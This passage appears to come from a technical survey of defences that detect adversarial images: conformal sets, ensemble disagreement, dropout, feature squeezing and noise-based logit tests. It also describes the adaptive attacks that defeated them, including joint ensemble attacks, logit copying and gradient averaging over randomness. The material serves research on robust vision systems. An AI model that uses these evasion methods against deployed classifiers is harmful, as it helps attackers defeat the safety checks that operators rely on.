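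The first term is the gap on clean data. The second accounts for the bin having only $m_k$ images, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. The third accounts for changes in confidence, and $L_k$ is the steepest gradient of the confidence at any clean image in the bin.

With vision transformers, the limit held for 90% to 99% of bins when the test images resembled the calibration images, so it isn't a strict guarantee. The formula suggests why. The gradient at the clean image doesn't determine how steep the confidence becomes further away, and a very confident network's confidence can be almost flat near the clean image. The second term covers sampling error but doesn't limit how many labels an attack can change. The limits were also loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the actual gap, though $R$ was only 0.1. They held for only 23% to 57% of bins with a different network on three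 datasets whose test images differed from the training images.

Conformal prediction, the method that earlier turned a score into a p-value, can also give a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A detector could accept an input only if the set has a single label. As with the p-values, the guarantee doesn't hold under attack. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), the set may then look certain while leaving out the true label, or it may keep the true label but grow too large to be useful.

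Inputs just above the threshold seem to be the most vulnerable. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied language models pressured by other models' answers. The true answer dropped out of the conformal sets most often in the 10% of cases just above the threshold, and calibrating each model separately didn't fix this.

Robust conformal methods restore the guarantee by allowing for the worst case. As *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) defines it, a robust set $\bar{C}$ must satisfy

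$$\Pr\left[\,Y \in \bar{C}(\tilde{X})\,\right] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

for every altered input $\tilde{X}$ within distance $\epsilon$ of the clean one. Suppose the ordinary method includes any label with a probability of at least 20%, and the designer can prove that no allowed change moves a probability by more than 10 points. An image arrives with 75% for "horse", 15% for "deer" and 10% for "truck". The ordinary set is "horse" alone. The robust set contains all three, since "deer" and "truck" might each have reached 20% before someone altered the image.

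Unlike a plain cut-off, this guarantees that if a detector accepts only single-label sets, at most a share $\alpha$ of all inputs can be both accepted and wrong, whatever the attacker does within the budget. However, the detector rejects more inputs. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) notes that an early method based on random smoothing, from Asaf Gendler and colleagues, often gives overly large sets because it raises the threshold in proportion to the perturbation size. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), later work has made the sets considerably smaller. Adversarial training also tends to enlarge the sets, even for clean images.

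*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) computes the score from a representation chosen so that an attacker's allowed changes don't affect it, rather than bounding how far those changes can move the score. This is easier for network traffic, where an attacker controls only some of the features, than for images, where they can alter every pixel.

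## Disagreement among several models

An attacker can make one network confident in a wrong label. A detector can run each image through several networks and reject it if their labels differ, because a change tuned to one network may not fool the others.

### Voting, unanimity and variance

A voting rule outputs the label that most models choose and rejects the input if too few choose it. A unanimity rule rejects the input unless every model chooses the same label. A variance rule uses the probabilities as well. If $F_m(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from model $m$, and there are $M$ models, the score is

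$$U(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \|F_m(x)\|_2^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} F_m(x)\right\|_2^2$$

One measure of disagreement adds up the variance of each class's probability across the models. If two models give "horse" 90% and 80% for one image, with the rest on "deer", the score is 0.005. If they give "horse" 90% and 60% for another image, the score is 0.045. A vote would treat the two images alike, because both models choose "horse" each time.

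A rule that accepts an image only when all models agree can reject many clean images. If three models each mislabel 5% of clean images, and their errors are independent, all three are right on $0.95^3$, or 85.7%, of images. At least one model is wrong on the other 14.3%, and the rule rejects nearly all of these. With ten models, at least one is wrong on 40% of images. The benefit of requiring three models to agree is that all three would be wrong together on only about one image in 8,000. A majority vote of the three would correctly label 99.3% of images without rejecting any of these.

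As with stacked tests, the more the models' mistakes overlap, the fewer clean inputs a unanimity rule rejects, but the fewer adversarial inputs it catches. If three models always made identical mistakes, they would never disagree, and the rule would accept every input, including adversarial ones.

Models can also be unsure without disagreeing. Deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, train the same network several times from different random starting weights and average the probabilities. If the average $\bar F$ gives "horse" and "deer" 50% each, every model may be torn between the two, or half the models may be sure of "horse" and half of "deer". The following score separates the two cases:

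$$D(x) = H\left(\bar F(x)\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\left(F_m(x)\right), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy $H$ measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. When two models both give "horse" 50% and "deer" 50%, each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and so does their average, which makes $D$ zero. This may happen with a blurred photograph. When one model gives "horse" 99% and the other gives "deer" 99%, the average still has an entropy of 0.69 but each model's prediction has only 0.06, so $D$ is 0.64. An attack that fools only one model produces this kind of disagreement. If an attack makes every model equally sure of the same wrong label, $D$ is zero again.

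### Why one image can fool them all

Models trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses, so an attack that fools one often transfers to the others. If an attack fooled each model half the time, independently, it would fool all of three models 12.5% of the time and all of ten 0.1% of the time, but transferability makes these estimates far too low. For linear models, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that how well an attack transfers depends directly on how similar the models are. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) examined ensembles that answer with a randomly chosen member. When the members shared an architecture and had ordinary training, standard PGD found images that fooled all of them, even without averaging gradients over the random choice.

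An attacker who has all the models doesn't need an attack on one to transfer to the others. They can include every model in the loss and search for one image that misleads them all. The linear cat-and-dog model from the start shows why this works even on unrelated models. Its clean score was 2.0 for "cat", and changes of 8/255 per pixel value could lower that by 4.8. If there are three such models, with the signs of their weights chosen independently, an attack on one typically moves the others' scores by only 0.09, so it hardly transfers.

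The attacker can instead move each pixel in the direction that lowers the score of at least two of the three models. For any one model, three quarters of the pixel changes lower its score and one quarter raise it, so the score falls by half of 4.8, or 2.4. All three scores end at about −0.4, and all three models classify the image as "dog".

Diversity makes the attack harder. Here, an attacker needs a perturbation budget of about 3.3/255 to fool one model, 6.6/255 to fool three and 8.9/255 to fool five. But the budget grows only with roughly the square root of the number of models, and real networks are much less independent than the models in this example.

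Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured shared weaknesses by counting how many altered versions of an input it takes to break a given share of a pool of models. On MNIST, a pool that varied in architecture, data and training needed more versions than one that varied only in its starting weights. They then trained 20 varied models further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher network. The number of versions needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, although the models were no easier to attack individually.

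Anyone who builds an ensemble by training small models to imitate one large one could miss this loss of diversity, since testing the models separately wouldn't reveal it. The count measures a detector's strength only indirectly, because it treats a model as broken whenever its label changes. It therefore includes cases in which the models give different wrong labels, and a unanimity rule would reject those.

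### Dropout as a cheap ensemble

Training and running several networks takes a lot of computation. Dropout is a substitute that takes less. It switches off a random selection of a network's units, so each selection acts as a slightly different network. Feinman and colleagues ran one network many times with dropout on and computed the variance score $U(x)$ over the runs.

Carlini and Wagner tested this method with 30 runs per image. On MNIST, with a threshold of 0.02, it detected 96% of attacks by two older methods and rejected fewer than 1% of clean images. It detected 75% of their own attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when those attacks targeted only the classifier. Few of the ten detectors they examined did so well on CIFAR-10.

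Their first adaptive attack, described earlier, relied on badly scaled probabilities, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. For the second, they sampled fixed dropout patterns, each of which gave an ordinary network, and minimised the sum of those networks' logit-margin losses. The attack doesn't use the variance score, but if enough of the sampled networks classify an image as the target class, a network with a new dropout pattern probably will too, so the variance will be low. The second attack succeeded 98% of the time.

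It did need larger changes. On MNIST, the mean L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, enough that people could begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1. This was the largest increase on that dataset among the ten detectors, but the changes were still invisible. A distance of 1.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each color value by about 5/255, which is within the usual benchmark limit.

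Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken". They reasoned that an attack that works for any dropout pattern is nearly as hard as one that must transfer to an unknown network, which on CIFAR-10 takes about four times the usual distortion. Images that work for any dropout pattern also help an attacker who can't see the network. On MNIST, such images fooled a second network, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the attacker accepted a distance of 4.23. Randomness therefore made the attack harder, but no harder than a transfer attack.

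### Ensembles trained to differ

A designer can try to reduce the members' shared weaknesses through training. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) did this specifically for detection, training the members to label clean images correctly and to disagree on images of random noise. To judge an input, the detector adds up each label's rank across the members and uses the lowest total as the measure of disagreement. If three members all rank "horse" first, its total is 3. If one ranks it first and two rank it second, its total is 5, and the detector may reject the image unless another label has a lower total. Because an attacker's changes are carefully chosen rather than random, members that disagree on noise may still agree on adversarial examples.

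Most later ensembles aimed to label attacked images correctly, and Tramèr and colleagues broke three of them in 2020. The first came from Tianyu Pang and colleagues, who trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with the loss

$$\sum_m L_{CE}(F_m(x), y) - \alpha H(F(x)) - \beta\, \mathrm{Vol}^2\left(\{F_m^{\setminus y}(x)\}\right)$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $F$ is the ensemble's combined output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term takes each model's probabilities without the correct class, scales them to length 1, and measures the volume they span. For two models shown a horse, this is the area of a parallelogram. It is 1 if one model puts its leftover probability on "deer" and the other on "truck", and 0 if both put it on "deer". The models can therefore agree on the right answer while differing about the wrong ones.

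The original tests used ten small steps, too few for the attack to finish. Tramèr and colleagues mostly ran the attack longer, with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one.

| Attack on the diversity-trained ensemble | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
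| Followed by an attack along the decision boundary | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The second ensemble, by Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami, is based on error-correcting codes, which add redundant digits to a message so that the receiver can repair mistakes. Each class gets a codeword of zeros and ones, and each network learns to output one digit. If the codeword for "horse" is 110100, the first network should output 1 for horses and the third should output 0. The system chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the outputs. Since each network learns a different division of the classes, Verma and Swami hoped that an attack on one network wouldn't fool the others.

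They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure was suspect because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image plain grey. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code passed the outputs through a sigmoid function and then two logarithms, which ruined the gradients. They removed these steps and used a margin loss, which cut accuracy to below 20%. They then tried each wrong class as a target, with five random starts for each, which cut it to below 5%.

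The third, EMPIR, took a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision. One used full precision, and the others rounded their activations to 2 bits and their weights to 4 or 2 bits. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD against the average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, whereas the original evaluation had reported 13.5% at the larger budget of 0.1.

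These attacks succeeded if the ensemble's final label was wrong, which is an easier goal than evading a disagreement test. An image could beat EMPIR by fooling two of its three networks, but a unanimity rule would have rejected it. The difference between the two goals can be larger with codewords. Suppose the codeword for "truck" is 011001, which differs from the one for "horse" in four digits. An attacker who starts with a horse image and flips three of those digits gets 011000, which is closest to "truck". A system that required a perfect match would reject that image.

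Tramèr and colleagues left this stricter rule as an exercise for the reader. It would lower accuracy on clean images, because six networks that each independently get 5% of digits wrong would fail to match the correct codeword 26% of the time. It would also force the attacker to control every network, but the attack on EMPIR already pushed all three networks towards the same error, and the attack on dropout did so for every sampled network. The 2020 results remove the main reason to expect rejection by disagreement to work for these ensembles, which was their apparent robustness, but don't prove that it fails.

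### Specialists and stacked detectors

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested disagreement more directly. They attacked a system by Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné that combines one general classifier with specialists, each trained on only some of the classes. For each class, Abbasi and Gagné trained one specialist on the classes that attacks most often confused it with and another on all the rest, which gives 20 specialists for ten digits.

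The system accepts a label outright only if the general classifier and every specialist that covers that label agree. Otherwise it takes a majority vote and can reject the input if the winning share is low. The specialists come in ten pairs, and each pair divides the ten digits between its two members, so exactly ten specialists cover each digit. An attacker who wants full agreement on "7" therefore has to fool 11 networks, the ten specialists that cover it and the general classifier.

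He et al. added up the losses of those 11 networks and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the sum, with randomly chosen target digits. The attack produced full agreement on the wrong digit for every MNIST image they tried, from a sample of up to 100. The mean distance was 2.50, about 81% more than for a single network. It was 1.86 when the target was a digit commonly confused with the original, so the system was weaker against the mistakes its specialists were chosen to catch. They didn't attack the CIFAR-10 version because its networks were too inaccurate to agree even on clean images.

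He and colleagues also tested whether three unrelated detectors would do better together. They combined three discussed earlier: Gong and colleagues' network, which takes the pixels as input; the network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers; and Feinman and colleagues' density test. The combination rejected an image if any of the three did. To attack it, they used the highest of the three detector scores in the extra-class construction described earlier, so that any successful image had to pass all three. On CIFAR-10, the mean distance rose from 0.11 to 0.18, but the changes to the images were still invisible.

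This is partly because the detectors shared weaknesses, even though their designers had worked separately. The table shows how often images made to evade one detector also evaded another.

| Images made to evade | Also evade the pixel network | Also evade the inner-layer network | Also evade the density test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel network | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | – | 92% |
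| Density test | 21% | 18% | – |

The density test added almost nothing, which is unsurprising because it had failed on CIFAR-10 in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Each of the two networks caught about half of the images made to evade the other, so a stack might stop an attacker who knew of only one of them. But the stack would also reject at least as many clean images as the inner-layer network alone, which already had a high false-positive rate.

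### Removing shared weaknesses

Later methods tried to measure shared weaknesses more directly. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) argued that earlier training methods had made the models' outputs differ but not their vulnerabilities. It started from the idea that networks rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice and small changes can alter. Networks trained on the same data learn many of the same features.

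DVERGE finds these features with a form of feature matching. Given a horse $x$ and a truck $x_s$, it looks for an image close to the truck that gives network $i$ the same inner activations as the horse:

$$x'_i = \arg\min_{z} \|f_i^l(z) - f_i^l(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $f_i^l$ is the output of layer $l$ of network $i$. The result looks like a truck, but network $i$ tends to call it a horse. DVERGE then trains all the other networks to call it a truck, and does the same for each network in turn. A network can satisfy this by learning different non-robust features from the others, so it doesn't have to give them up, as it would in adversarial training. This is why the method costs less accuracy on clean images.

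Yang and colleagues reported that attacks on one member almost stopped transferring to the others, and that adding members made the ensemble more robust to transfer attacks. They designed the ensemble to resist attackers who can't see the models, and suggested adding adversarial training to protect against those who can. As the linear example showed, an attacker can still succeed by attacking the members jointly, even when attacks don't transfer between them.

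Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi introduced another method, GAL, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019). GAL trains the members' gradients to point in different directions, so that a perturbation that fools one member doesn't fool the rest. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggested that low agreement among such members could also reveal tampered inputs, but left this to future work. TRS, from 2021, also penalises similar gradients.

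Making each model in an ensemble more robust can make the ensemble less diverse. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) limited how fast each model's output could change with its input. This made each model harder to fool, but it also made the models more alike, so attacks transferred between them more often. The thesis proposes a training method called LOTOS to restore diversity, and reports better resistance to black-box attacks.

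*Learning from Peers* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to how these ensembles are trained. ADP (the diversity training that Tramèr and colleagues broke), GAL and TRS update all members with one shared optimiser, so an adjustment that helps one member can harm another. DVERGE updates each member separately but doesn't account for attacks on the whole ensemble. The paper's method also updates members separately, but trains on attacks against the whole ensemble. It had the lowest transfer rates in the comparison. Like most of this work, the paper aims for correct labels and doesn't test a rule for rejecting inputs.

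### The multi-scale ensemble

A single network can also supply several predictions to compare. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) observed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, classifiers attached to its inner layers mostly still classify it as a dog. They used this in a defence that first makes copies of the image at four resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across for CIFAR-10), adds random noise and small shifts, and feeds them to the network together. It then collects a prediction from each of several layers and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

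CrossMax is meant to stop one prediction from dominating. Suppose two layers give "dog" a logit of 4 and "car" 0, and a third, under attack, gives "dog" 0 and "car" 12. The averages are 2.7 for "dog" and 4 for "car", so averaging would choose "car" because of one layer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit, which leaves (0, −4), (0, −4) and (−12, 0). It then subtracts the highest value for each class, which changes nothing here because both are zero. Finally, it takes the median for each class, 0 for "dog" and −4 for "car", so it chooses "dog". For layers of one network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the median with a value of fixed rank, such as the third-highest.

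They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at the 8/255 budget, without adversarial training. Some adversarial training raised accuracy to 78% and 51%, better than any model then on the RobustBench leaderboard. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, which is common in robust models.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the public code to retrain the version without adversarial training. They found that both the randomness and CrossMax obstructed the gradients. To test the original attack, they rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, which confirmed that it was too weak.

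The main change was to attack a version of the defense that uses a plain average instead of CrossMax, then test the resulting images on the original defense. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Using images made for the averaged version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
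| Also averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

An earlier version of the evaluation reported a more complete break, but a bug had let the attack's changes grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected attack. The adversarially trained models were not public, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't test them.

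When an attacker targets only the final output, the layers disagree, and a detector could use that disagreement to catch oblivious attacks. But an attacker who includes the layers in the loss can alter enough of their predictions to change the combined label. CrossMax doesn't require every layer to agree. A rule that required full agreement would be harder to beat, but it would also reject more clean images.

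### Recent detectors that pool several scores

In 2026, researchers returned to combining detectors. *USAD* pools several statistics because each misses some adversarial examples, and which ones it misses depends on the network. One statistic caught every AutoAttack example on one wide residual network, but its detection rate varied more on other attacks. The pooled detector caught more than 86% of examples from every standard attack on the additional architectures tested, including a vision transformer.

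Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, added a detector to the image encoder CLIP. Three small models, called heads, each score the encoder's internal features for signs of an attack. Two read features from its 4th, 8th and 12th blocks, and the other reads only the 12th. VoteAlign puts the three scores $s_j$ on a common scale and averages them:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \frac{s_j(x) - b_j}{a_j}$$

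Here $b_j$ is a reference value for clean images and $a_j$ is the spread of the middle half of their scores. If $S(x)$ exceeds its threshold, the system runs a fourth model, a simple linear classifier, and rejects the image only if that model also classifies it as an attack.

Requiring both cut false alarms by 62% compared with the average alone, and raised the number of missed attacks only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066, averaged over ten training runs. In the main test, VoteAlign caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks at a budget of 3/255 and rejected 27 of 100,000 clean images. The best competing detector caught 95.56% and rejected 89. VoteAlign's lowest detection rate across five attacks was 99.48%. At the main test's rates, a system that received 100 attacks among a million inputs would catch essentially all of them and raise about 270 false alarms, so 27% of its alarms would be real,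 a share that few published detectors come close to.

All five attacks targeted only the classifier, though, and the four models are not fully independent because they all read the same features from a single pass through the encoder. An attack that exactly matched features at those three blocks would therefore fool all four models and CLIP itself. Matching all three blocks within 3/255 may be difficult, but the published tests don't measure how difficult.

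## Disagreement across altered copies of one input

A detector can also get several predictions from a single classifier by altering the input and classifying it again. A photograph of a horse should still get the label "horse" after a little blurring or random noise. If an attack has made the classifier label it "truck", that label depends on a precise pattern of small changes, which blurring or noise may disturb.

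The alteration has to be strong enough to disrupt an attack but mild enough to preserve predictions on clean inputs. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. With colours rounded to 5 bits, the classifier correctly labelled 40% of the images made with one Carlini-Wagner attack. Rounding to 4 bits raised this to 84%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.6% to 93.1%.

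### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues used two main kinds of alteration, which they call squeezers. The first reduces colour depth. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. To reduce this to 4 bits, the squeezer multiplies each value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 15, rounds the result and divides by 15, so 0.62 becomes 9.3, then 9, then 0.6. This rounding removes tiny changes to many pixels. The second kind smooths the image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, often 2 by 2 pixels, which removes large changes to a few pixels. Another method averages each patch with similar patches elsewhere in the picture.

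The detector classifies the original and each squeezed copy, then takes the largest difference between their probabilities:

$$s(x) = \max_j \|F(x) - F(q_j(x))\|_1$$

Here $q_j(x)$ is the copy made by squeezer $j$, and the L1 distance adds up the absolute differences over all classes. The detector rejects the image if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold.

| Attacked horse | Horse | Deer | Truck | L1 distance from original |
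|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 3% | 92% | – |
| Colours rounded | 15% | 5% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Smoothed | 75% | 10% | 15% | 1.54 |

In this made-up example, rounding hardly affects the attack but smoothing mostly undoes it. The score is 1.54, above the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, so the detector rejects the image. The L1 distance counts every shift in probability twice, once for the class that loses it and once for the class that gains it. A threshold of 1.14 therefore lets 57 percentage points of probability move between classes before the detector rejects an image.

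Comparing the classifier's outputs on the original and squeezed images works better than classifying the squeezed image alone. If a system classified only a version with each pixel rounded to black (0) or white (1), an attacker could send an image with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see plain grey, but rounding would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Comparing outputs would probably catch this, because the classifier would give the grey original a different label.

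Xu and colleagues chose each threshold so that at most 5% of a set of clean images scored above it. They then tested the detector on up to eleven attacks per dataset, none of which was designed to evade it.

| Dataset | Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

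A companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), had reported similar figures for Carlini-Wagner attacks, with detection accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10.

The detector was weaker against simple attacks than its averages suggest. On CIFAR-10 it caught almost every Carlini-Wagner example, but only 21% of those from the one-step fast gradient sign method and 55% from its iterative version. Xu and colleagues suspected that squeezing works better against small perturbations and that these two attacks make larger ones. Yet the iterative attack changed each value by at most 0.008, a quarter of the usual 8/255 budget.

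### Attacks that survive squeezing

He and colleagues, whose attacks on specialists and stacked detectors are in the previous section, attacked an early version of feature squeezing in 2017. They built the median filter into the network and followed its gradient. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the search, checked after each step whether the rounded image was also misclassified, and restarted from different random changes. Every attack in the table succeeded on all the images they tried. The table's figures are average L2 distances.

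| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour depth only (1 bit, 3 bits) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 by 2 median filter only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector using both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

In the CIFAR-10 column, beating the combined detector took a smaller change than beating rounding alone. It should take at least as large a change, because an image must nearly always stay misclassified after rounding to pass the combined detector. The search against rounding alone evidently missed closer adversarial examples, and a better search would probably lower these distances further.

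The attacked CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals, so the detector rated them as less suspicious. A distance of 0.601 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 3/255, which nobody would notice. On MNIST, the same calculation for a distance of 4.76 gives a change of 0.17 per pixel, which a person could see.

In the final version of their paper, Xu et al. replied that He et al. had used a threshold of 0.3076, while the published MNIST detector used 0.0029. When Xu et al. ran the attack against this stricter detector and their own network, it succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 44% or 24% when the attacker needed a particular one. Many of the altered images were barely recognisable as digits. With changes clipped to 0.3 per pixel, the attack succeeded on at most 1% of images.

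The last figure is weak evidence, because the attack minimised L2 distance and never aimed for a limit of 0.3. But there is good reason to expect some robustness on MNIST. Most pixels are close to black or white, so a change of 0.3 can't push them past the cut-off of 0.5, and the rounded copy hardly changes. Photographs lack this protection. The published CIFAR-10 detector used 5-bit colour, which has levels 0.032 apart. Every value is therefore within about 0.016 of the point where it would round differently, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can move every value to another level.

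On CIFAR-10, however, the difference in thresholds favors the attacker, because the published threshold of 1.14 is much looser than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had already beaten. The published detector did add a third squeezer, which averages similar patches, and neither group attacked it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that existing attacks, run at stronger settings, readily got past the joint detector with little visible distortion.

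Xu and colleagues also suggested randomising the squeezers. When they drew the cut-off between black and white at random around 0.5, the untargeted attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%. It rose to about 47% when the attacker optimised against cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. Using three cut-offs is a crude way to average over the defence's randomness, and an attacker could sample far more.

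### How noise moves the logits

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found that adding random noise to an attacked image seldom restores its correct label but does shift the logits towards the correct class. They attributed this shift to the attacked image's closeness to its original. In one test, attacked CIFAR-10 images were about 13 times closer to their originals than to any other image in the dataset, so random noise should favour the original class over the rest.

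If the classifier labels the image $y$, the test computes, for every other class $i$,

$$S_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_y\big) - \big(Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y\big)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ is random noise and $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ is the average over many noisy copies. This is how far class $i$ gains on the predicted class when noise is added. Some pairs of classes are naturally easier to confuse, so the test subtracts the average gain for clean images with label $y$ and divides by its standard deviation. It rejects the image if the result exceeds the threshold for any class $i$.

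Suppose the classifier labels an attacked image of a horse "truck", with logits of 12 for "truck" and 5 for "horse". Across noisy copies of the image, the logits average 8 and 7. The gap has shrunk from 7 to 1, so "horse" has gained 6 on "truck". If "horse" gains 0.5 on average for clean images of trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standardised score is (6 − 0.5)/0.8, or about 6.9. The class with the largest gain also suggests the image's true class.

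On CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the test detected 99.1% of PGD attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, it detected 99.8% with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. A small classifier trained on the scores also corrected most of the labels, raising accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 2.6% to 92.7%.

Roth and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defence. They ran PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. The test still caught 71.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.5%.

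### Too close to the boundary or too confident

Tramèr and colleagues found out why by rearranging the formula:

$$S_{y,i}(x) = \big(Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i\big) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[Z(x+\delta)_y - Z(x+\delta)_i\big]$$

The score is the predicted class's lead without noise minus its average lead with noise. Ordinary attacks make this drop too large in two opposite ways. The Carlini-Wagner attack is designed to find the smallest change that works, so its images lie just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class has almost no lead and noise pushes them back across. PGD keeps raising its loss after the label has changed, which gives the wrong class a very large lead. Noise may remove much of that lead without changing the label.

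The numbers below are invented, and the detector rejects any drop above 3.

| Image labelled "truck" | Lead without noise | Lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| PGD on noisy copies | 45 | 38 | 7 |

Averaging PGD's loss over noisy copies of an image makes the wrong label more likely to survive noise, but the loss does not limit that label's lead over the others on the noise-free image. To evade detection, the attacker needs an image whose lead, and the drop in that lead under noise, are both typical of unattacked images.

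Tramèr and colleagues achieved the first property by matching each adversarial image's logits to those of a clean image from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the test caught only 17% of the images. A version of the test with ten sources of noise, which needs thousands of predictions per image, caught 10%. It did worse because each threshold has to be looser to keep the combined false-positive rate down.

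For the second property, they averaged the matching loss over noisy copies:

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_\delta \|Z(x'+\delta) - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where $x_t$ is the clean image being copied. Detection fell to 0%, and the classifier was still wrong every time.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, reached the same result independently. Their attack copies the average logits, with and without noise, of clean images in the target class instead of the logits of a single image. They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that takes the clean and noisy logits as input and can detect patterns the original formula misses. The table gives true-positive rates at a 5% false-positive rate for one noise strength.

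| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues' test | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| Same loss, averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit copying | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Since both detectors reject 5% of clean images, the images made by logit copying passed more often than clean ones did.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried to fix the neural network detector by training it on examples of logit copying. It caught 62.7% of these, but only 1.7% when an attack targeted the new detector directly. After repeated rounds of training, each with fresh attacks on the detector, it caught 2.9%. This is fairly strong evidence that an ordinary network's logits don't contain the information a detector needs. The evidence is weaker for adversarially trained networks, whose logits are harder to copy with a small perturbation.

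Averaging the predictions over altered copies, instead of comparing them, has not worked either. A defence called mixup inference makes 15 blends of each input, each 60% input and 40% another image, and averages their logits. Its designers applied it to an already hardened CIFAR-10 network with 42.5% accuracy under attack, and reported about 57% against an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the blending step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, only 1.4 percentage points above the network without mixup inference.

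### Noise stability plus a nearby boundary

An attacker who makes an adversarial image resistant to noise usually pushes it deep into the wrong class. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tries to catch this with a second check. The check is based on the observation that random noise rarely changes a clean image's label, while a gradient attack changes it within a few steps. Both are true because misclassified regions closely surround the image but are so thin that random changes almost never hit them.

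Their detector therefore makes two measurements. The first is feature squeezing with noise as the squeezer:

$$\Delta(x) = \|F(x) - F(x+\delta)\|_1$$

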